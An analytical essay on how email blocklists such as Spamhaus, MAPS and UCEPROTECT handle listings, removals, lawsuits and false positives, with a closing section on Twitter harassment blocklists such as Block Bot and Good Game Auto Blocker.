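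Listed parties need a private way to request removal. The operator should reply within two days and must reply within seven, unless it has already told the person that more discussion is pointless. It must not use its own list to block these requests, as MAPS reportedly did to Alan Bechtold in 1998. It should not add conditions for removal once a listed party has met the published ones.

Under the 2012 code of practice, an operator may charge subscribers but must not charge listed parties for removal or for "faster handling". That wording rules out the main defence of UCEPROTECT's fees, that listed parties can wait seven days instead of paying, because a payment to skip the wait is a fee for faster handling. Lewis and Sergeant admit that accusations of a protection racket can be entirely unfair, but they ban the fees anyway because the uproar also damages other blocklists. They recommend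 that administrators avoid lists that charge such fees.

The technical rules deal with lists that fail. An operator of a list of addresses should always list the test address 127.0.0.2 and must never list 127.0.0.1. A subscriber can then tell what state the list is in with two queries:

| Answer for 127.0.0.2 | Answer for 127.0.0.1 | State of the list | Effect on a server that rejects at one hit |
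|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Not listed | Working | Rejects listed senders |
| Listed | Listed | Listing everything, like Osirusoft | Rejects all mail |
| Not listed | Not listed | Empty, like SORBS | Rejects nobody |
| No answer | No answer | Closed or under attack | Delays mail, then usually accepts it |

An operator closing a list must warn its subscribers beforehand, preferably for a month or more, and must not list the whole internet. To solve Jared's problem, Lewis and Sergeant also suggest redirecting the list's queries to addresses where no machine exists and letting other computers store that direction for a week. Queries then mostly stop reaching the operator, and the subscriber's mail slows down enough for somebody to investigate, but no message bounces. The operator should also keep the domain registered indefinitely so that it does not become a "booby trap" for a later owner.

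By these standards, Proofpoint handled the closure of SORBS fairly well. It did not list every address, and it planned to keep control of the domain. However, it did not give a month's warning, which would have taken little effort.

### Does responsibility rest with the subscriber?

Lewis and Sergeant hold subscribers responsible for what they block and give them eleven questions to ask before adopting a list. The questions include whether the list's policies are clear, how long it has been running, whether similar sites use it and whether its removal pages work.

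There is much truth in this. Harris Interactive got most of its mail through by dealing with America Online and Microsoft while MAPS still listed it. Most administrators have apparently declined to use UCEPROTECT, which has limited the harm from its Level 3 entries more than any complaint to UCEPROTECT has. An administrator can also avoid blocklists entirely. OODA Loop (2003) quoted the managing director of an Australian broadband provider who did so because using one meant passing control to somebody else.

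The argument depends on subscribers continuing to monitor the list after they sign up. Lewis and Sergeant themselves note that tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list without monitoring it well. One of Levine's blocklists was still receiving more than 100 queries a second, though he had not updated or publicised it for over a decade (Levine, 2021). Another operator in the same exchange was getting about five a second for a list he had closed more than ten years earlier. Either operator could have cut off mail to real people by adding one wildcard record.

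Subscribers also cannot easily check the blocklists they rely on. An Osirusoft subscriber could not have used the eleven questions to find out whether a particular SPEWS entry was fair. Li and colleagues add that most mail providers lack the resources to build their own blocklists, while some operators regard rejecting mail as the provider's responsibility. As a result, neither providers nor operators have much reason to prevent bad entries.

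Those entries often harm people who neither subscribe to the list nor send spam. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* examined 151 public blocklists and found that about 60% contained at least one address that several users shared at the same time, and about 53% contained at least one that providers reassign from one user to another. An entry for a reused address could block up to 78 users, or last as long as 44 days. The study also surveyed 65 network operators and found that they often used blocklists to block traffic directly.

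The courts have not filled this gap, at least in California. Jared's list named Pallorium, an investigation agency, as an open relay. His system was supposed to let anyone remove a mistaken entry, but when the agency's president phoned to report one, Jared swore at him and hung up. Pallorium sued. In January 2007 the appeal court held that section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protected Jared because he had given others the technical means to restrict material he considered objectionable, and that it was irrelevant whether his filter blocked too much. Another clause of the law protects those who block such material themselves in good faith, so a listed party may be unable to recover damages from either the operator or the subscriber.

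It seems fair to hold subscribers responsible for choosing a list and deciding whether one hit is enough to reject a message. They cannot reasonably be held responsible when an operator changes the list's meaning overnight. Lewis and Sergeant implicitly accept this division, since their shutdown rules would be unnecessary if subscribers were to blame for every consequence of a bad answer from the list.

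### Removal with no questions asked

Operators can avoid most arguments with listed parties by removing any address on request. The Passive Spam Block List (PSBL), which Rik van Riel created in or before 2003, lists servers that send mail to its spamtraps and lets anyone remove any entry for any reason. Van Riel thought that nearly all the machines sending him spam would never send him a legitimate message, but that people whose mail server a spammer had abused should still be able to reach him.

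Spammers could remove themselves too, but they do not seem to have done so often enough to ruin the list. In a 2007 test on one administrator's mail, PSBL caught 41% of spam over ninety days, and its false-positive rate stayed below 1% for eleven weeks. About 9% of the spam it caught came from addresses missing from Spamhaus, the most widely used blocklist.

Lewis and Sergeant recommend the policy for lists that detect spam well and add entries fast. The reason is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a spammer sends mail constantly and requests removal as often as the operator permits, once every $L$ hours, and the list takes $t$ hours to catch it again. If $t$ is less than $L$, the spammer is off the list for

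$$\frac{t}{L}$$

of the time. With one removal allowed per week, a list that needs three minutes to catch the spammer leaves it free for 0.03% of the time. A list that needs 24 hours leaves it free for 14%. If there is no limit on requests, a program can ask for removal after every new entry and keep the spammer almost permanently unlisted. Lewis and Sergeant accordingly suggest limiting the rate of requests and lengthening the lockout for repeat offenders.

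Li and colleagues measured those two detection times using test servers, which appeared on Spamhaus after three minutes and on PSBL after about a day. Real spammers probably hit more of PSBL's traps than the test servers did and get caught sooner. Still, PSBL's good results may depend partly on spammers not bothering to game a list of its size.

Automatic removal suits entries based on something software can observe again. MAPS listed Media3 because of the customers it hosted, and a list that dropped such entries on request could not detect the problem again and would have no pressure left to apply. The choice of criteria therefore largely determines how hard appeals will be. In June 2025, Levine remarked that running a useful blocklist is very hard because everyone on it insists that the entry is a mistake. Jon Lewis (2025), in *blocklists Amazon AWS cloudfront WAF block*, replied that it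 need not be, depending on whether the criteria are clear-cut enough for code to detect.

### How operators treat removal now

Li and colleagues reviewed the websites and public reports of 29 blocklist providers. Most remove entries automatically after a time and also let listed parties ask for earlier removal, usually after proving that they own the server and explaining the abuse. This is broadly what the 2012 code recommends. Six providers make requested removal difficult, and each of them departs from a different part of the code or from its ban on fees:

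| Provider | Obstacle to early removal | What Lewis and Sergeant recommend |
|---|---|---|
| GBUdb | Takes no requests | Offer at least a web page for requests |
| JustSpam | The address must be off 14 other popular blocklists | Tie removal to the cause of the entry |
| S5h | The request must come from the listed address | Do not restrict who may ask |
| UCEPROTECT, SPFBL and Backscatterer | A fee, up to $500 at the most expensive | Charge listed parties nothing |

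Some of these obstacles serve a purpose. S5h's rule is meant to stop a spammer exploiting someone else's open relay from clearing the relay's record, but it also shuts out customers of a mail-hosting company, who share the listed server and cannot send a request from it on their own authority. Two of the three lists that charge fees have a common origin, because Backscatterer began in 2007 with entries that UCEPROTECT had dropped from its own lists.

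Automatic expiry works better. When Li and colleagues got their harmless servers onto 13 address blocklists, 12 of the lists removed them without a request after 3 to 30 days. Six of these, including Spamhaus and UCEPROTECT, did so after seven days. PSBL took 14 days, though anyone could have removed the entry sooner.

A week is a long time for a business to have its mail rejected by mistake, and the code suggests that the fastest lists could remove entries sooner. Spamhaus listed the test server within three minutes and kept it listed for seven days. If it had dropped the entry after a few hours, it could have relisted a real spammer almost at once, though shorter listings would help spammers who pause between bursts. SpamCop came closer to this approach, repeatedly removing and relisting the researchers' servers over three days, at intervals of five minutes to an hour.

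## Spamhaus: how one blocklist became the default

Spamhaus, which listed the researchers' server within three minutes, runs by far the most widely used email blocklists. It is a non-profit company organised under UK law and has compiled DNSBLs for more than 25 years. Small, non-commercial mail servers can query its lists for free, while commercial users buy a subscription.

Price and timing probably explain part of Spamhaus' lead. MAPS stopped giving the RBL away around 2001, and two free competitors, ORBS and Osirusoft, had closed by the end of 2003. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, most filtering software that can query a DNSBL now includes a Spamhaus list as an option or as the default. An administrator who never compares blocklists is therefore likely to end up using Spamhaus.

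### Separate lists for separate problems

Spamhaus keeps several lists, each with its own criteria and its own way off:

| List | What is on it | Who adds entries | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Addresses that spammers, or companies serving them, control or use | Researchers | The network's owner reports a fix and Spamhaus accepts it |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | Addresses that send low-reputation mail | Software | Usually expires three days after the last detection; quick removal on request, within limits |
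| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Hijacked or infected machines | Software | Expires some time after the bad behaviour stops |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Ranges that should not send mail directly, such as home connections | Internet providers and Spamhaus | Anyone running a proper mail server on a fixed address can exclude it in about 15 minutes |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Domain names with a poor reputation | Mostly software | Expires when the domain no longer meets the criteria; free removal requests |

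Separate lists limit false positives because the right lifetime for an entry depends on the problem. Suppose malware on an office computer sends spam for four days before somebody removes it. If the entry expires three days after the last detection, the address spends seven days on the list, and three of those days (43%) come after the problem has gone. With a 30-day expiry, the share rises to 88%. For a professional spammer who uses one address for a year, the share with a 30-day expiry would be only about 8%. A single list with one expiry period would keep office computers listed too long or remove professional spammers too soon.

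Spamhaus has investigators maintain the SBL, which holds 30,000 to 40,000 entries. They could not maintain the XBL by hand, because software makes about 650,000 new detections a day, according to Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)*. Investigators therefore work on the entries that most need human judgement, such as those for web hosts that serve spammers but send no spam themselves.

Subscribers also have to apply each list at the right point. People at home normally send mail through their provider's server, but their home IP address can still appear in the message's headers. A subscriber that checks only the connecting server against the PBL will accept this mail. One that checks every address in the headers will reject it, even though it was sent properly. *Busting Blocklist Myths* (2021), published by Spamhaus Technology, the project's commercial partner, calls this use of the PBL "a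 recipe for disaster".

If criminals hack a bakery's website and put a fake bank login page on it, Spamhaus lists the affected hostname in the DBL instead of the whole domain, with a separate code for abused but legitimate sites. Subscribers can ignore that code if they would rather risk a few phishing links than lose the bakery's mail.

In Word to the Wise's *How many blocklists do we need?* (2016), a consultant who was one of MAPS's first employees argued that no single list could handle every kind of abuse and keep false positives low. The examples above support this, but separate lists help only if subscribers use the distinctions between them. Spamhaus also publishes a combined list, ZEN, which lets a server check the SBL, CSS, XBL and PBL in one query. The response includes a code for the list that matched, but a server that rejects mail on any match treats an infected laptop the same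 as a criminal hosting company.

The SBL also keeps some of the pressure that MAPS put on providers. If a network ignores entries for a long time, Spamhaus may extend them to the network's own servers, wider address ranges or the entire network. Only the network's owner can request removal, so an innocent customer has to persuade a provider to ask, and that provider may already have ignored Spamhaus for months. Spamhaus alone decides whether to grant the request.

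Spamhaus gives more warning than MAPS apparently gave some of its targets. It emails the responsible network when it makes an SBL entry, and it issues "informational listings", which warn a sender without blocking mail. In 2022 it issued so many of these that senders complained. Spamhaus Technology acknowledged that the "sudden blast of listings was a shock" and promised to introduce them more slowly, but said they would continue. Miller (2023), in *UPDATE*, announced that a sender would first get an early warning outside the SBL, then an informational listing, and then, only after ignoring both, an entry that blocks mail.

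Senders have little choice but to take Spamhaus's warnings seriously because so many mail servers use its data. MAPS had to fight marketers in court over confirmed opt-in, but Spamhaus can expect senders to listen when it recommends the same practice, which it calls double opt-in.

### From $11.7 million to three dollars

In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with existing contracts and future business, after Spamhaus put it on its list of known spammers. Spamhaus had the case moved to a federal court and objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, but then withdrew its answer and announced that it would no longer defend itself. In the final appeal opinion, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) found the reasons for this unclear.

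The judge entered a default judgment, which made Spamhaus liable without a trial, and awarded e360 $11,715,000. Only an affidavit from David Linhardt, who ran e360, supported that figure. Most of the award, $9,250,000, was for deals that Linhardt said e360 had lost with prospective customers, according to the trial court's later opinion in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*.

Spamhaus came back to the case once e360 started trying to collect. In August 2007 the appeal court held that Spamhaus had waived its objection to jurisdiction, so the default judgment stood. But according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the court threw out both the damages and the injunction because the affidavit alone could not establish the loss with reasonable certainty. The case went back to the trial judge, and e360 only had to prove how much money it had lost.

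It did this remarkably badly. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning under oath. The company missed a court deadline for answering written questions, and its late answers named 16 new witnesses and raised the claim to about $135 million. The judge excluded the new witnesses and limited e360 to its original figure. Its estimates kept changing anyway:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 awarded |
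| Evidence exchanged before trial | $135,173,577 claimed |
| Revised exhibit offered at trial | $122,271,346 claimed |
| Closing argument | $30,000,000 claimed |
| Trial court's decision, June 2010 | $27,002 awarded |
| Final appeal, September 2011 | $3 awarded |

The trial judge accepted only one of Linhardt's assertions, that three customers who together paid e360 about $27,000 a month had left because of Spamhaus and would otherwise probably have stayed another month. The judge awarded e360 that month's payments, plus one dollar for each of the other two claims. On appeal, Spamhaus pointed out that the $27,000 was revenue. e360 would have had to pay some of it out in royalties, and had offered no evidence of how much would have been profit. The appeal court reduced the award to one dollar for each claim.

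Spamhaus (2011) announced a victory, and financially it was one, but the default judgment still stood, including for defamation. No court had examined whether e360 belonged on the list. The company had asked who at Spamhaus decided to list it and never got an answer. The appeal court saw no harm in that, because the question mainly concerned liability, which the default had already settled.

Hamilton's opinion also states that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" and only provided a list for others to use. That agrees with the division of responsibility in the 2012 code of practice, but the court was explaining why Spamhaus's staff would not know how much of e360's mail had bounced, not ruling that an operator is blameless.

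The e360 case is better evidence that Spamhaus could survive a lawsuit than that its listings were accurate. Alan Brown, who ran ORBS, could not have paid a judgment of NZ$42,000. Spamhaus survived a judgment of $11.7 million, though it took five years and two appeals, and e360 had gone out of business by the end. Being in Britain presumably helped Spamhaus, because an Illinois company would have found it harder to collect there.

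### How many mail servers rely on Spamhaus

Li and colleagues measured blocklist use with Coremail, a Chinese email company with more than 20,000 business customers. They searched for the names of DNS blocklists in 190 million bounce messages that Coremail received in the 15 months ending in September 2023. Bounces from 307,244 domains included at least one. Over 90% of those domains used Spamhaus, and SpamCop came second with about 5%. About 95% of the domains relied on a single list provider.

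The last figure is probably too high. If a server checks Spamhaus first and rejects at the first hit, its bounces do not show which other lists it uses, and a small domain may have sent Coremail's customers only a few bounces. The method also misses subscribers who use a blocklist only to add to a spam score. But of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used DNSBLs, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The researchers also sent mail to 15 popular email services from a server on Spamhaus's list, and seven of them rejected more than 99% of it.

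Most of these domains probably never chose a blocklist. Microsoft's outlook.com handled the mail for about 60% of them, so Microsoft made the decision for roughly 186,000 domains. This also gives Microsoft some power over Spamhaus, which could lose much of its reach if a few companies stopped using its data. Harris Interactive's dispute with MAPS showed how little a blocklist entry matters once the largest subscribers let the mail through.

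### Hitting a spamtrap by accident or by design

Spamhaus and most other blocklist operators depend on spamtraps, which are hidden email addresses that either never belonged to anybody or were abandoned by their owners. Nobody has a reason to write to these addresses, so operators assume that a sender who does has harvested addresses from web pages or leaked databases.

Honest senders can also hit a trap, for instance by mistyping an address. Coremail's customers sent 64,785 messages to Spamhaus traps in 15 months, most commonly to misspellings of well-known mail domains. On 6 February 2023 they sent 1,690. That day, other companies rejected 476,108 messages from Coremail's servers because Spamhaus had listed them, compared with a daily average of 18,847. That is about 280 rejections for each message that reached a trap. Some of the 1,690 may have been real spam, but most of the people whose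 mail bounced had presumably sent nothing to a trap.

Someone could also get a harmless server listed on purpose. Li and colleagues got their harmless test servers onto the lists of 14 providers, including Spamhaus. This never took longer than 24 hours, and most of the entries lasted at least a week.

The researchers reported the problem to all 14, and five acknowledged it. SPFBL promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike said defences would be hard to afford. GBUdb and SURBL recognised the danger but said it had not affected them much. Spamhaus had not answered when the paper went to press.

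Blocklist operators can protect well-known servers by keeping a private list of addresses never to block. These lists seem to have large gaps. Li and colleagues checked 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular email services and websites, and 77% appeared on at least one blocklist within two months. Spamhaus listed 17%. Many of those entries may have been correct, since every large mail service has some customers who send spam, but they suggest that an attacker could deliberately get well-known companies' servers listed too.

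Four domain registries, the companies that manage endings such as .xyz and .online, appear to go much further than rejecting mail by taking blocklisted domains offline. Together they run 51 such endings, and they rely mainly on Spamhaus. One of them, Radix, acted within about a day. A business listed on the DBL by mistake could lose its website before anyone there had heard of Spamhaus.

### Secret evidence

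Spamhaus withholds much of its evidence. It will not describe the exact behaviour that puts a machine on the XBL or, in most cases, the criteria for the DBL. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* also rules out giving listed parties samples of the spam behind a CSS entry. The SBL is more open, because each entry has a page describing the problem.

The secrecy is useful because spammers who knew the exact threshold for an entry would stay just below it, and because spamtraps only work while spammers cannot recognise them. Two smaller blocklists show listed parties the messages that got them listed, and Li and colleagues warn that this can help attackers find the traps. Fully explaining a listing to someone who appeals can therefore make the list less effective for everyone else.

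In August 2025, the server for the North American network operators' mailing list appeared on Spamhaus's CSS blocklist, although it handled nothing but that mailing list. Fields (2025), one of the mailing list's administrators, did not know why and remarked that Spamhaus gives little information. By the next morning the server was off the blocklist and the delayed mail was going out. Fields complained that members often click "report spam" when they should unsubscribe, which may have caused the listing, but nobody in the exchange could confirm it.

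The outcome was reasonable for Fields, who needed working mail more than an explanation. But an administrator who doesn't know the cause of an entry can't prevent the next one. Outsiders can't tell whether this entry was a false positive, and without knowing that for individual entries, they can't calculate the list's error rate.

Li and colleagues, with no inside access, identified more than 140,000 domains whose mail went to Spamhaus traps. Attackers with enough skill and patience could evidently do the same, which makes it harder to accept keeping the traps secret from ordinary listed parties.

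Publishing the traps would make this worse. Li and colleagues suggest that operators wait for evidence from several traps before listing a server, and that they publish how long and how often an address has been listed. An independent auditor could also check entries confidentially. If the auditor found ten mistakes in 1,000 random entries, Spamhaus could publish an error rate of about 1% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5% to 1.8%) without revealing any traps. The 2012 code of practice already asks operators to record the reason for each entry, which the auditor could check.

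### Measuring errors and disagreement

Spamhaus describes its false positives as "extremely low" but gives no figure. The older studies that Li and colleagues review measured mostly what blocklists missed. In 2004, seven DNSBLs together missed 20% of spam sources. Another study from that period found that Spamhaus listed only 5% of the addresses in one network of hijacked computers. At one university in 2014, DNSBLs caught an average of 74% of spam each month, with frequent false positives. Spamhaus has changed a great deal since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to its present quality.

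False positives are harder to count than missed spam, which arrives in somebody's inbox. Lloyd, Hernandez-Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob call them "nearly impossible to discover en masse" in *Block and Roll*, a 2023 paper from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. They suggest instead checking how many of the world's most popular domains are on a blocklist. This would reveal the most disruptive mistakes but miss a wrongly listed dentist or parish council.

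The 2020 study of reused addresses showed that even a correct entry can block the wrong people. An error rate that counted only mistaken entries would leave these people out.

Comparing lists does not show which is right, because they overlap so little. Lloyd and colleagues found that most pairs of lists shared less than about 5% of their domains. Where the overlap was much larger, one list had usually copied from another. SURBL, for example, contained 85% of the domains on OpenPhish, so a domain that appears on both may have been detected only once.

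More recent data come from lists that protect people browsing the web and work on the same principle as the DBL. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists of dangerous domains and found only 665 names on all three, although two of the lists shared more than 55,000. They also checked the lists against the 1.79 million different names that users of an American research and education network looked up in a week. One list would have blocked 2,907 of those names, another 236 and the third 27. None of the names looked up was on all three lists, and only 30 were on two.

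If the two larger lists were independent samples of the same set of threats, their overlap would give an estimate of how many threats existed. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ names on the two lists and $m$ names on both, the estimate is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{2907 \times 236}{27} \approx 25{,}400$$

On that reading, the larger list caught only about 11% of the dangerous names that people looked up. But the overlap could also be small because the lists contain false positives, which two lists would rarely share, or because their operators define threats differently, which Plonka and colleagues consider part of the explanation. They found one operator consistently blocking a popular domain that another took care never to block. They could not easily find out why any particular name was on a list, so they had no simple way to separate these explanations.

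The small overlap also weakens the obvious alternative to relying on Spamhaus alone, which is to consult several sources, as Li and colleagues advise mail providers to do. Blocking only names that appear on at least two lists would avoid most false positives, but in the web data it would have cut the number of blocked names from 3,140 to 30. Email blocklists may well overlap more than these three do, since a large spammer hits many operators' traps. Still, a subscriber should check how much two lists overlap before deciding how to combine them.

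### What concentration buys

A large operator can do more than a volunteer with a few servers. Spamhaus has staff working around the clock, rebuilds the SBL every five minutes and distributes its data through more than 80 servers around the world. Spamhaus Technology claims that an address or domain can be listed within 20 seconds of detection. Joe Jared had no comparable staff or server network when attackers flooded Osirusoft.

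Concentration also helps listed parties in one way. A company whose mail is bouncing can usually fix the problem by dealing with Spamhaus, which charges nothing for removal. If mail administrators relied on 50 different operators, the company would have to find out which ones had listed it and follow a different procedure for each, and some operators would probably never reply.

The main drawback is that one mistake now does much more damage. If 50 blocklists had equal shares of the market, a server wrongly listed by one of them would lose about 2% of its mail to subscribers, whereas one wrongly listed by Spamhaus can lose nearly all of it. That also makes Spamhaus the most rewarding list to manipulate for anyone who wants to get a competitor or critic blocked.

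Subscribers also depend on Spamhaus's terms. Spamhaus is phasing out its original free query service in favour of accounts with Spamhaus Technology. If a server sends too many queries, or sends them through a public DNS service, Spamhaus may return an error code beginning 127.255.255. The code does not mean the sender is listed, but a mail server misconfigured to treat every answer as a listing would reject all its mail, much as Osirusoft's subscribers did.

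The 2012 code of practice relies on subscribers to leave a bad list, but this is a weaker check on Spamhaus than it was on ORBS. An administrator who left Spamhaus would get more spam until they found another list of similar quality. Outlook.com customers who wanted to leave would also have to change their mail provider.

On balance, the concentration has probably been good for email. Spamhaus has lasted longer than most of its early competitors, and its separate lists and free removal avoid several of their worst practices. But this judgement rests on how Spamhaus has behaved so far, and its market share would be just as large if it started behaving worse. Subscribers can easily limit the damage by exempting the people they already correspond with from the blocklist, as some companies did for MIT when ORBS listed it. Such exemptions would have let through many of the messages that bounced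 on 6 February 2023, regardless of how Spamhaus assessed Coremail's servers that day.

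## Harassment blocklists on Twitter: Block Bot, Good Game Auto Blocker and Block Together

Spamhaus lists servers and domains, whose owners can usually fix whatever caused an entry. In 2012, Twitter users began sharing blocklists of people. By default, anyone could message anyone else, so a crowd could send one person a large amount of abuse with only a few seconds' effort from each member, while the target had to block the accounts one at a time. *Bot-based collective blocklists in Twitter* (Geiger, 2016) describes how volunteers responded with software that blocked every account on a shared list for anyone who subscribed.

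Unlike an email rejection, a Twitter block stops the blocked account from reading the subscriber's posts as well as from sending the subscriber messages. A listed person who visits the subscriber's profile sees a notice of the block, but the notice doesn't name the list responsible, whereas an email bounce often does. Posts from blocked accounts still appeared in Twitter's search results, including hashtag searches.

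### Block Bot: moderators and severity levels

Block Bot, the first of these lists, grew out of the hashtag #BlockSaturday, which one user used to post the names of accounts he thought worth blocking. According to *Online Harassment and Content Moderation* (Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2018), it first served feminist atheists in a movement called Atheism+. Its moderators later added people who harassed transgender users. They also added supporters of GamerGate, a 2014 movement that claimed to stand for ethics in games journalism and became notorious for the abuse of women who made or criticised games.

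Two moderators had to agree before Block Bot blocked an account, but any one moderator could unblock it. This made wrongful blocks less likely and easier to correct. MAPS had a similar rule for removals in the 1990s, when any board member could take an entry off the RBL.

The rule works best against carelessness and private grudges. It does less to prevent biases that the moderators share, and Block Bot's moderators probably shared some. Boing Boing's *Whack-A-Troll with Collaborative Social Blocking* noted that all five administrators belonged to the Atheism+ forum. One moderator told Jhaver and colleagues that most of the transgender people who had worked on the list were trans women, whose idea of a blockable offence might differ slightly from other people's.

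Block Bot sorted its entries into three levels, and subscribers chose which to block. Brown (2015) quoted the definitions in *Block Bots Automate Epistemic Closure on Twitter*. Level one covered threats, harassment, hate speech and similar conduct by accounts that the moderators thought nearly all subscribers would want to ignore. Level two covered slurs, ridicule and victim-blaming. Level three covered accounts that were merely "tedious and obnoxious".

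The levels worked much like Spamhaus's separate codes, since a subscriber who only wanted protection from threats could stop at level one. At level three, it is hard to say what would count as a false positive. Brown, a journalist at the magazine Reason, found that one of its regular contributors, who had argued about GamerGate on Twitter, was listed at level three. Brown thought her colleague neither harsh nor unprofessional, but nobody can disprove a charge of being tedious. Block Bot's website openly stated that an account belonged on the list if a moderator thought so, and that readers should sign up if they trusted the moderators' judgement. That would satisfy the 2012 code of practice for email blocklists, which lets an operator use any criteria it discloses. This disclosure was less satisfactory for listed people, because someone who heard only that a person was "on the Block Bot"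 could not tell whether that person had made threats or was just tedious.

### Good Game Auto Blocker: listing people by whom they follow

In 2014 Randi Harper, a software engineer, wrote Good Game Auto Blocker (GGAB), a program that chose blocklist entries without moderators. It collected the followers of five prominent GamerGate accounts and listed anyone who followed at least two of them (Gosse and O'Meara, *Blockbotting Dissent*, 2018). Harper kept a list of exceptions for accounts that met this rule but did not belong on the blocklist. Jhaver and colleagues give the threshold as more than two accounts, but GGAB's own description, which Brown quoted, gives it as "more than one".

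The difference between two accounts and three is larger than it looks. Suppose 10,000 GamerGate supporters each have a 60% chance of following any one of the five accounts, and 50,000 onlookers, such as journalists and curious gamers, each have a 10% chance. If a person follows each account with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of following at least $k$ of the five is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{5}\binom{5}{i}q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

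With these invented figures, the rule gives:

| Rule | Supporters listed | Onlookers listed | Share of entries that are supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 9,130 | 4,073 | 69% |
| Three or more | 6,826 | 428 | 94% |

If people chose each account they followed independently, a stricter rule would therefore have spared most onlookers and missed about a quarter of the listed supporters. In practice it would have spared fewer onlookers, because a reporter who follows one GamerGate account for work will probably follow several. Because she wrote about such disputes, Brown had followed a number of people she found obnoxious, and she was on one of the two lists herself.

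Some accounts would have met almost any threshold. The fast-food chain KFC was on GGAB because its company account followed back the people who followed it. Harper's exceptions could cover such cases, and KFC was off the list by April 2015, but they only helped accounts that somebody had noticed. No threshold could fix the rule's more basic fault, which was that it detected interest in GamerGate when GGAB's users wanted to block harassers. Many supporters of the movement presumably never sent anybody abuse.

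GGAB's fixed rule offered speed and scale. It blocked between 8,000 and 10,000 accounts, and Geiger counted more than 3,000 subscribers by mid-2015. A Block Bot moderator conceded to Jhaver and colleagues that subscribers might see a fixed rule as more objective, but maintained that human moderators would make fewer mistakes. The researchers heard many complaints about GGAB's false positives and none about Block Bot's, but they had recruited their interviewees through GGAB, so this is weak evidence that human moderators make fewer mistakes.

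### Block Together and personal lists

Good Game Auto Blocker reached its subscribers through Block Together, a free website that volunteers launched in August 2014. Unlike Block Bot, which maintained one list, Block Together let any Twitter user share the accounts they had blocked and let others subscribe with a few clicks. It could also block accounts that were new or had fewer than 15 followers, which helped against harassers who opened a new account each time they were blocked.

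Personal blocklists differ from moderated ones because people block others for many reasons, including a failed romance or a dull argument, and don't write down their criteria. Block Together let users share these lists publicly without requiring anyone to separate harassers from people blocked for other reasons. Twitter soon added its own sharing feature, as Ingram reported in *When do Twitter block lists start infringing on free speech?* (2015).

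### How operators revised their lists

Geiger followed the public discussions around these tools for twelve months, subscribed to several and interviewed developers. The operators kept changing their procedures as they found problems. The changes included an appeals board with a formal process for reviewing accounts that might have been wrongly blocked, and a way for moderators to record why they had added an account. Some operators began to require a second moderator's approval for additions that any moderator could previously make alone. Some also split one list into several because people disagreed about what deserved a block.

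Email operators had most of these ideas by 2012, and it is encouraging that people facing a different kind of abuse settled on similar remedies. But Geiger anonymised most of the cases, so it is unclear which lists made which changes. Geiger also did not measure whether wrong entries became rarer or appeals succeeded more often.

At least one of the changes addressed a real danger. A Block Bot moderator told Jhaver and colleagues that a fellow moderator had once acted irrationally and blocked a number of people who did not deserve it. The other moderators repaired the damage and added technical safeguards. Moderators also disagreed in good faith, and the worst disagreements arose when one of them wanted to block somebody close to the group's social circle. The interviewed moderator described a couple of these episodes as "pretty terrible".

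Twitter blocklists also raise a problem that email blocklists do not. Some of the abusive accounts belonged to transgender people, many of whom depended on Twitter to meet others like themselves. Given the high suicide rate among transgender people, one interviewee asked whether it was right to cut such a person off from that community, a decision that a second moderator's approval does not make easier.

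### What subscribers and blocked people told researchers

Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 14 subscribers and 14 people whom GGAB had blocked. To find the blocked group, they downloaded GGAB's list, which then had 9,823 accounts, and removed those that were inactive, new, verified by Twitter, based outside the United States, or unusually quiet or busy. They kept accounts that used GamerGate terms in at least 30% of their posts and contacted the 100 that the others mentioned most, in order. They found the subscribers by similarly ranking the followers of GGAB's Twitter account. About one in five people they contacted agreed to talk.

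This was a sensible way to find people with strong views and plenty of experience, but it excluded the most likely false positives. KFC would have failed the 30% test, as would most reporters and onlookers. The blocked interviewees were central figures in the movement that GGAB was built to block, so their complaints are weak evidence of how often it blocked the wrong people. The researchers did not check what any interviewee had posted. People who follow a tool's Twitter account probably like it more than those who tried it and gave up.

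The subscribers mostly described great relief. One had compared GamerGate to men's rights activism and then received hundreds of tweets an hour for about a week, until he installed a blocker. A Block Bot moderator said people had told her they could not be online without it. Others benefited only modestly because harassers could open new accounts.

None of the subscribers seemed troubled by the people their lists blocked by mistake. They unblocked anyone whose tweets they missed, and one reasoned that blocking less than 1% of Twitter's users would hardly narrow the range of people he could hear from. Another said he cared much more about harassment harming him and his career than about a minor inconvenience to a stranger.

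This attitude is reasonable for each subscriber, and it explains why subscribers are poor judges of a list's fairness. A mail administrator who blocks a customer's correspondent will hear about it from the customer, but a Twitter subscriber rarely notices that a stranger is missing. Nearly all the harm from a false positive therefore falls on the listed person, whose complaints the subscriber has blocked.

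All 14 blocked interviewees thought it was unfair that they were listed. Their feelings ranged from disgust to amusement, and some defended other people's right to block them. Several did not know of any appeals process or thought appealing was not worth the trouble. Two asked to be removed from a list. One said the operators refused because of whom she had retweeted. That reason follows the same logic as GGAB's rule, which the appeal was supposed to correct. The other got no reply and thought only the rich or famous could expect one.

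Block Bot handled appeals better in one respect, because its moderators saved the tweets behind each entry and showed them to any listed person who asked. Often the person then dropped the matter. Unlike Spamhaus, Block Bot had no secret traps to protect, but publishing the whole list made the moderators easier targets for angry people on it.

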